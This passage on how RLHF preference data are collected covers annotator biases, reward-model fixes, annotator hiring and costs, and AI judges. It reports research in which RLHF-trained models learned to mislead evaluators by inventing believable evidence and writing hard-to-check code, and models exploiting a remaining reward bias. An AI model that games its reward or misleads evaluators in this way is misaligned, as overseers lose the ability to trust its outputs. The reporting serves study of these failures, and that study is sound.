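The two responses often agreed with the user equally. Excluding these ties, the response that agreed more won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Some of this preference is good judgement, because a response should agree with a user who is right. The large figure for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because the voter there is also the user and may well prefer a response that takes their side in a quarrel.

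Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset with many valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons, but a reward model trained on it may still learn that agreement is good in general. A reward model can likewise learn that length is good in general if most of the longer responses in a dataset really are better.

### Position on the screen

When annotators compare two responses, they may remember the second one better because they have just read it. With many responses, they may tire before they reach the end and choose from those near the top.

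*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) presented answers in random order and found that workers were less likely to choose the first answer than the last when they saw two, but preferred those at the top when they saw eight. The effect of position grew with the number of answers, which is a concern for rankings of up to nine responses like InstructGPT's. However, the workers only had to pick one answer, and annotators who must rank every response have more reason to read them all.

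In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, people favoured the second response by 5.1%. The paper notes that this may not all be position bias, because stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first response.

A standard reward model can't learn to prefer a position, because it scores each response separately and isn't given its position. But if annotators favour the second response, and one language model's responses usually appear second, the reward model can learn to favour that model's style.

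### Responses that persuade without being correct

In all these cases, annotators judge responses by something easier to see than correctness. Reinforcement learning can exploit any such shortcut, including ones nobody has identified.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the result in two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, who had experience in reading tasks, could consult the text but had only three minutes. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

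Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers, but it made people more likely to approve them. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
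| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models had learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue consistently for one answer. Their programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests evaluators thought of. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs in the programming task.

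In the programming experiment, the reward was whether the program passed two easy tests, not a score from a learned reward model. The researchers chose these tests to imitate how their evaluators checked programs. Models trained with correctness as the reward misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak reward caused most of the problem, though the experiments used strict time limits and models with only about 7 billion parameters.

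### Preventing the errors during collection

Showing responses in random order is the simplest remedy for position effects, and it works well. An annotator may still favour the second response, but every response has the same chance of being second. Random order also helps developers find careless annotators. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) describes some who always choose the same side and others who do so only when they are confused or tired. With random placement, a careful annotator should choose left and right about equally often, so a strong preference for one side is easy to notice.

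Developers can control for length by showing annotators responses of similar length, which makes the comparisons more informative about other qualities. The 2020 project kept only human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly so that they would overlap in length with the model's summaries. But if every pair is matched, the reward model learns little about when a user wants more detail, so some pairs should differ in length for a good reason.

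More time and access to sources should help annotators catch false claims. Groups of three to five people without time limits produced the correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task, so careful readers could evidently solve it. Yet time alone may not be enough, because the first reward model in the table also learned from people with no time limit, and the language model trained with it still became more misleading. Annotators must also make the checks available to them, which those at Anthropic who preferred responses with broken web links did not do.

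Expert annotators know more facts, but they can share the same habits. Hosking and colleagues suggest training a knowledgeable group of annotators, though they didn't test this. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had a median of ten years' experience, and response length still had a large effect on their choices. Experts probably help most against false beliefs, such as the one about gravity, and less against a preference for whatever looks thorough.

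The choice of annotators and questions may matter for sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of annotators, citing the small effect in Community Alignment. But that dataset also differs in its prompts, responses and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that the annotators made the difference.

### Correcting the reward model afterwards

Developers can remove comparisons from an existing dataset until longer and shorter responses win equally often. Singhal and colleagues did this with the WebGPT data, and the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is little better than chance.

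Adding examples worked better. The researchers took a response to one prompt, paired it with a preferred response to a different prompt, and marked the second as worse because it didn't answer the first prompt. This reduced the correlation to 0.35 and raised accuracy slightly, to 62.5%. The new pairs don't target length, but a model can't use length to tell which response fits the prompt.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs that targeted the errors by marking the exaggerated response as worse. The share of pairs on which reward models disagreed with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on a general benchmark stayed about the same. Most of the disagreement remained, and the method requires someone to decide in advance which features are errors.

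Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid that requirement. Their reward model splits its internal description of a response into two parts and uses only one to calculate the score. Training pushes information that predicts people's preferences into the part used for scoring and out of the other, which is meant to hold irrelevant features such as length. The researchers report higher accuracy and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

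This approach is limited because the model still learns what is relevant from the annotators' choices. If annotators consistently choose longer responses, length helps predict their preferences, and the comparisons alone can't show that the model should ignore it. Nor can they reveal the error of the five annotators who believe that the moon has no gravity. A reward model can learn that N is better than P only from someone who knows it, or from a source that contradicts the annotators.

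Corrections can also create new errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a reward model for one bias, such as length, can lead the language model to exploit another, such as formatting. It also cites tests in which two methods of reducing length's influence more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. A reward model corrected in this way could prefer J to M even when the user asks for ten sentences.

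## Who does the ranking, what it costs, and when AI models do it instead

People who have similar backgrounds, or who learned the task from the same employer, are more likely to make the same mistakes, so the quality of a preference dataset depends partly on whom the developer hired.

### The people who ranked for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired their 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. They kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with people who did the task full-time. Because some prompts would touch on sensitive subjects, candidates first took a screening test, which looked at four things:

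- how often the candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
- how often the candidate ranked responses as the researchers did
- how well the candidate answered a few sensitive prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7
- for which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The team set soft cutoffs of at least 75% agreement on sensitivity and on rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but the final choice was subjective. The question about cultural groups was not scored. The team could not legally hire by demographic group, so they used the answers to this question to choose annotators who together could recognise offence to many groups.

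The ranking test partly selected for annotators who shared the researchers' taste, because a careful candidate who disagreed with them could fail. The cutoff was also high, slightly above the 73% rate at which the chosen annotators later agreed with each other, although the test may have used easier examples.

New annotators then went through training and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room, where the researchers could answer a question for the whole team at once. This probably made the rankings more consistent, but it would also have spread any mistake in the researchers' answers.

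Nineteen annotators, about half the team, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, so the full group may have looked different. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Americans and Filipinos together make up only 39%, although Ouyang and colleagues describe the group as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. Bangladesh is in South Asia. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 89% had a university degree.

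### Whose preferences the data hold

Ouyang and colleagues say that their method aligned the model with a specific group of people, not with "human values" in general. The annotators and the researchers who instructed them influenced the model, and OpenAI's customers also had a large influence because they wrote most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which favoured people in the employees' networks. At least 96% of the prompts were in English.

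Customers and the people who use their products can also want different things. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible. For a prompt like the moon landing one, the child has no influence on the data. A customer writes the request, researchers decide that helpfulness comes first, and an annotator who knows neither the parent nor the child picks the response.

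The InstructGPT paper suggests giving more weight to the judgements of a minority group's members when a text particularly affects that group, or training models that can follow the preferences of different groups. It adds that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. Weighting annotators this way requires several judgements of the same responses, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one annotator because using more would have cost too much.

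### More comparisons, or more labels for each

A developer who can pay for 30,000 labels, each one person's choice between two responses, can have 30,000 comparisons judged once each or 10,000 judged three times each. By the earlier estimate from InstructGPT's agreement rate, one annotator picks the better response up to 84% of the time and a majority of three about 93%, if all pairs are equally difficult and annotators make mistakes independently.

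| | One label each | Three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct | 25,200 | 9,300 |
| Wrong | 4,800 | 700 |
| Information about which responses are better | 11,000 bits | 6,400 bits |

The last row uses the standard measure from information theory. A certain answer to an even yes-or-no question provides 1 bit. An answer that is right 84% of the time provides only 0.37 bits, and one that is right 93% of the time provides 0.64. Taking the majority of three labels therefore costs three times as much as using one label but provides less than twice the information. If the developer keeps all three votes instead of only the majority, the total rises to about 7,100 bits, still well below 11,000.

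Once the first two annotators agree, which happens on 73% of comparisons, a third label can't change the majority. If the developer asks a third person only when the first two disagree, 30,000 labels are enough for about 13,200 comparisons, with the same 93% accuracy.

Single labels are therefore a reasonable choice for training a reward model, as long as new prompts and responses are cheap, as they were for OpenAI. Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, where one wrong label counts against a model that gave the right answer. They are also the only way to find out where people disagree. With single labels, the developer can't tell whether the 4,800 choices counted as wrong are mistakes or a minority's considered view. For the same budget, the developer could compromise by having 27,000 comparisons judged once and another 1,000 judged three times.

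### What a contract costs

Developers rarely publish what they pay. The most detailed public account comes from Nathan Lambert, who helped commission human-written training data at the AI company Hugging Face. According to the November 2026 version of his book on RLHF, collecting preference data well costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. In its example of a smaller contract, the supplier delivers weekly batches over six weeks for about $500,000. The buyer uses the early weeks to correct the instructions and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

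Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that buyers of such a contract discard much of the first batches, which raises the real price of the data they keep. If a third of all the data is unusable, each remaining comparison costs 50% more than the contract price.

The book describes a market that favours sellers. Suppliers have a limited number of good annotators and give priority to large or famous customers. They often discount the first batches to attract buyers. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Some suppliers delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. This is probably one reason why, according to the book, no open model in 2026 comes with all its human preference data and a description of how the developer collected them.

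This is one buyer's experience in a secretive industry, and large AI companies may get better terms. But Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a finished model, mainly because few teams have the staff and software to use the data in time.

### Why preference data lose value

Rankings become less useful as the model changes, because annotators compare responses from a particular version of it. The annotator who ranked OpenAI's four moon landing responses D > C > A = B gave the reward model evidence that an explanation is better than a line such as "Explain gravity". That is still true, but a later model hardly ever writes such lines. Its responses look more like J (short, plain and accurate) and M (plain and accurate, but long), and the old ranking contains almost no evidence about which of those is better.

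The reward model will still score J and M, but it has to extrapolate from quite different texts. Reinforcement learning then favours whichever type of response scores higher, even if the difference in scores is accidental. Developers therefore try to collect comparisons of responses from the current model or a closely related one. Researchers call such data **on-policy**, borrowing a reinforcement learning term for data that come from the model being trained. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

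The book cites research in which on-policy data worked better than popular public datasets that pool responses from many models. It also says that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, and it doesn't say how quickly comparisons become less useful. Some surely stay useful longer than others. For example, K falsely says that the moon is gone during the day, so a preference for J over K provides information about accuracy that applies to any model.

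Demonstrations have less of this problem, because a good explanation of the moon landing is a good example for any model to learn from. Buyers of demonstrations are therefore in less of a hurry.

### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can also save money by paying only for labels that the reward model needs. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, look for pairs where the model doesn't yet know which response is better. For each pair, the model estimates the difference between the two scores and how far that estimate could be off. The method then calculates:

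remaining uncertainty = possible error − size of the estimated difference

If the result is negative, even the largest plausible error wouldn't change which response wins, so another label has little value. Here is how this might look for three of the pairs in the moon landing example, with invented numbers:

| Pair | Estimated difference | Possible error | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
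| D and A | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| J and M | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| K and L | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

A method that always picks the least certain estimate would choose D and A, although the winner is already clear. One that picks the closest pair would choose J and M. Zhao and Jun's method chooses K and L, the pair whose order is most in doubt.

In theory, Zhao and Jun's method can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and a label for one gives no information about the others. The score difference is 1 in 99 of the pairs and 0.1 in the last. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a method that spreads its labels almost evenly needs about 10,000 to get every pair right, while Zhao and Jun's needs about 200 because it soon stops collecting labels for the 99 easier pairs.

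Real prompts have a lot in common, so the gain should be smaller. Zhao and Jun tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, choosing 50 pairs at a time and repeating the experiment 50 times. The resulting reward model predicted people's choices more accurately than reward models trained on pairs selected in five other ways, including at random. It also tended to pick better responses from sets of eight, though some of these differences were within the margin of error. They trained only a simple scoring layer on top of a small fixed language model, so how many labels a developer would save when training a full reward model is uncertain.

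Close pairs are also where annotators disagree most, and the method assumes that no pair is exactly tied. For example, "Explain gravity" and "Explain war" are about equally useless as explanations of the moon landing, so a developer using the method could keep buying labels for that pair for a long time without getting a clear answer. If annotators can declare a tie, the developer can stop buying labels for the pair.

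### Users who judge responses to their own prompts

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. These labels cost the company almost nothing, and they cover the current model's responses to questions people really ask. The user also knows what the prompt meant and can test the responses in ways a contractor can't. For example, a parent who asked about the moon landing can read both explanations aloud and see which one their child follows.

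However, nobody pays users to choose carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that the usual checks don't work here either, because the company can't give users test questions with known answers or make them judge the same pair again. Their solution is to take the two responses from different models, one of which is known to be better. An attentive user should prefer the better model more often than a careless one does. If p is the share of all people who would prefer the better model's response to a given prompt, a user chooses it with this probability:

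P = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

The number η (eta) measures a user's attention, from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for choosing as the population would. If the better model wins 74% of the time on average, a fully attentive user should choose it in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and one who chooses at random in about 25. The company can therefore usually tell the two users apart.

Cai and Li trained language models on choices from 400 simulated users, then repeated the training without the 20% who seemed least attentive. This raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. The filter didn't help when both responses came from the same model, as expected. However, a reward model made the attentive users' choices, and the careless users chose at random, as the formula assumes. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find careless users of this kind if they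 exist, but it doesn't compare real users with paid annotators.

Real users may also have unusual tastes. A parent who always wants the shortest explanation might consistently choose the weaker model, and the filter would treat this as carelessness. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that the better model has the same average win rate for every user. When this is not true, they suggest grouping users by the kinds of prompts they write.

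Users are also poor judges when they have a stake in the answer. In the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, people often preferred responses that agreed with their invalid claims about morals or relationships. Lambert's book mentions the question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, which was inspired by John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers. The best choice probably depends on the prompt. A parent who asks for an explanation for their child can judge it better than a stranger can, but a stranger is the better judge of who was right in the parent's quarrel with a neighbour.

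### How an AI annotator ranks responses

The developer gives an AI annotator the prompt, the responses and usually some criteria, and asks it for scores, a choice or a ranking. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared these formats. The table shows how much work nine responses would take in each format and how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, matched people's choices on the MT-Bench benchmark. In all three formats, GPT-4o gave its judgement without explaining it first.

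| Format | Prompts needed for nine responses | Times the model reads each response | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response separately | 9 | 1 | 83.2% |
| Compare every pair, in both orders | 72 | 16 | 85.9% |
| Rank all nine at once | 1 | 1 | 85.9% |

The percentages overstate GPT-4o's performance because the researchers counted only pairs on which the human judges were unanimous, about 62% of the total. Newer models may do better. But getting comparisons from a single list still takes by far the least work.

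Wang and colleagues also found a better way to turn a language model's judgements into scores. Before the model writes a score, it calculates a probability for every score it could write. Developers usually take the most likely score, but an average weighted by the probabilities preserves slight preferences and was more accurate in 92 of 120 tests. With a small Llama model that scored responses separately, averaging raised accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench, from 72.2% to 79.3%, mainly because fewer pairs tied.

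Asking the model to reason before it gave a score often made its judgments worse. Wang and colleagues think reasoning commits the model to one line of argument and removes its initial uncertainty. They tested only one reasoning prompt per format and used models that weren't specially trained to reason, so the finding may not apply to the models of 2026.

### Order effects and cycles

Like people, AI annotators can favour a response because of its position. The standard remedy is to ask about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Suppose a model sees response J first and gives it a 90% chance of being better than response M, then sees M first and gives M a 60% chance. The two choices contradict each other, so a developer who looks only at the choices has to record a tie. Averaging J's two probabilities, 90% and 40%, gives 65%, which makes J the winner.

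When the small Llama model could also declare ties, averaging the probabilities before making a choice raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, so its contradictory answers still contained useful information.

Order effects are harder to correct in lists. Ranking all the responses at once was the most accurate list method that Wang and colleagues tested, but also the most sensitive to the order of the responses. Asking GPT-4o to compare each pair within the same prompt reduced the order effect but lowered accuracy. Nine responses can appear in 362,880 orders, too many to try, but a developer could shuffle the list several times and average the results.

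Pairwise judgements can also form cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, review earlier studies and conclude that cycles are common among AI annotators, especially weaker ones. One of those studies found more cycles when the items were close in quality. A developer can count them from the number of wins alone. For n responses, where response i wins sᵢ comparisons:

number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

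The first term counts all groups of three responses, and the sum counts the groups in which one response beats both others. If J beats K, L and M, and these three have one win each, then J beats both others in three of the four groups, which leaves one cycle, among K, L and M.

The **coefficient of consistency** compares this count with the largest possible number of cycles:

coefficient = 1 − (number of cycles / maximum number of cycles)

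The maximum for four responses is two, so the coefficient here is 0.5. An annotator who chose at random in every pair would also average 0.5 with four responses, and 0.3 with nine. A developer should therefore compare the coefficient with its average for random choices, particularly in short rankings.

A model can produce no cycles and still be unreliable. If it picked a random order for each run and answered every question according to that order, it would never contradict itself within a run, but its ranking would change from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend measuring consistency both within and between runs. Neither measure can detect a mistake that the model makes every time. In their tests, Llama had the fewest cycles, and Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. The models were ranking homeless households and emergency patients by priority, so the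 results may differ when models rank responses to prompts.

### Where AI annotators still differ from experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a judgement that even experts find difficult. It asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research, then checked whether models preferred the same ones. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only labels they gave with "strong" confidence. On the resulting 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert.

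With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

The human figure also needs some caution, because discussion and the confidence filter probably left pairs that were easier to agree on. The labels record what experienced researchers prefer, not which projects would succeed, so a model that disagreed with them could occasionally be right. But Baig and colleagues built the benchmark because developers want models to automate safety research, and a model that can't recognise what experts value would be a poor substitute for their judgement there. The benchmark result contrasts sharply with GPT-4o's 86% on everyday prompts, so a model's success as an annotator in one field is weak evidence of how it will do in another.

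### Should AI annotators replace people?

Cost is the most obvious reason to use AI annotators. Lambert's book describes AI-generated data as far cheaper and easier to revise than human data. If a developer finds a mistake in the instructions, an AI annotator can judge everything again, while a team of contractors would need weeks and a larger budget. An AI annotator can also judge the current model's responses as soon as they are generated, which avoids the delay that makes human comparisons go out of date. According to the book, AI preference data performed about as well as human data in academic studies.

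The main danger of using one model is that it tends to repeat its mistakes. When 40 people make 30,000 choices, some of their individual habits cancel out, but if one model makes them all, any bias it has can affect every comparison. The reward model may then learn to treat that bias as part of quality. Asking the same model three times doesn't raise its accuracy from 84% to 93%, as it would if its mistakes were independent. Pokharel and colleagues list known biases of AI annotators, including a preference for long responses and for the model's own writing. The second is a particular problem when a developer uses a model to judge its own successors.

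Human preferences still shape the rankings that AI annotators produce, because people write the criteria and the annotators' own training usually included human judgements. This influence is harder to trace than that of human annotators. Ouyang and colleagues could at least survey the people whose choices they used.

These objections don't seem strong enough to justify paying people for every label when the prompts are routine and the criteria are clear. They are good reasons to keep a set of human comparisons as a check, and to collect a new set whenever the prompts or the model change substantially. In the moon landing example, an AI annotator could probably reject K for its false claim and L for its vocabulary. But it has no more direct evidence than an adult contractor about whether a six-year-old would rather hear J or M, and much less than a parent has.

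### What people still rank in 2026

How far AI models have replaced people depends on the kind of data. According to Lambert's book, AI models now write most example answers for training, because they do so better than most people could at that scale. The shift is less clear-cut for preferences, and leading AI companies still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI models do much of the scoring, but people still create the tests and decide the correct answers. TASTE, for example, needed experts' comparisons to measure how far the models differed from the experts.

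A program can make some comparisons without a human or AI annotator. If a prompt asks for an answer in lower case, a developer can generate one response with that instruction and one without it, then have a program check which one complies. The same method would work for a moon landing prompt that asked for exactly three sentences, but not for the instruction "to a 6 year old", because no program can verify whether a response follows it.

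Companies also pay for ordinary users' preferences to test products. Lambert notes in the lecture that Arena, which grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within about eight months of launching a testing service for companies. Human comparisons are therefore still in demand, though much of that demand may now be for choosing between finished models instead of training new ones. The companies that train the latest models don't publish the exact mix of human and AI preferences they use.
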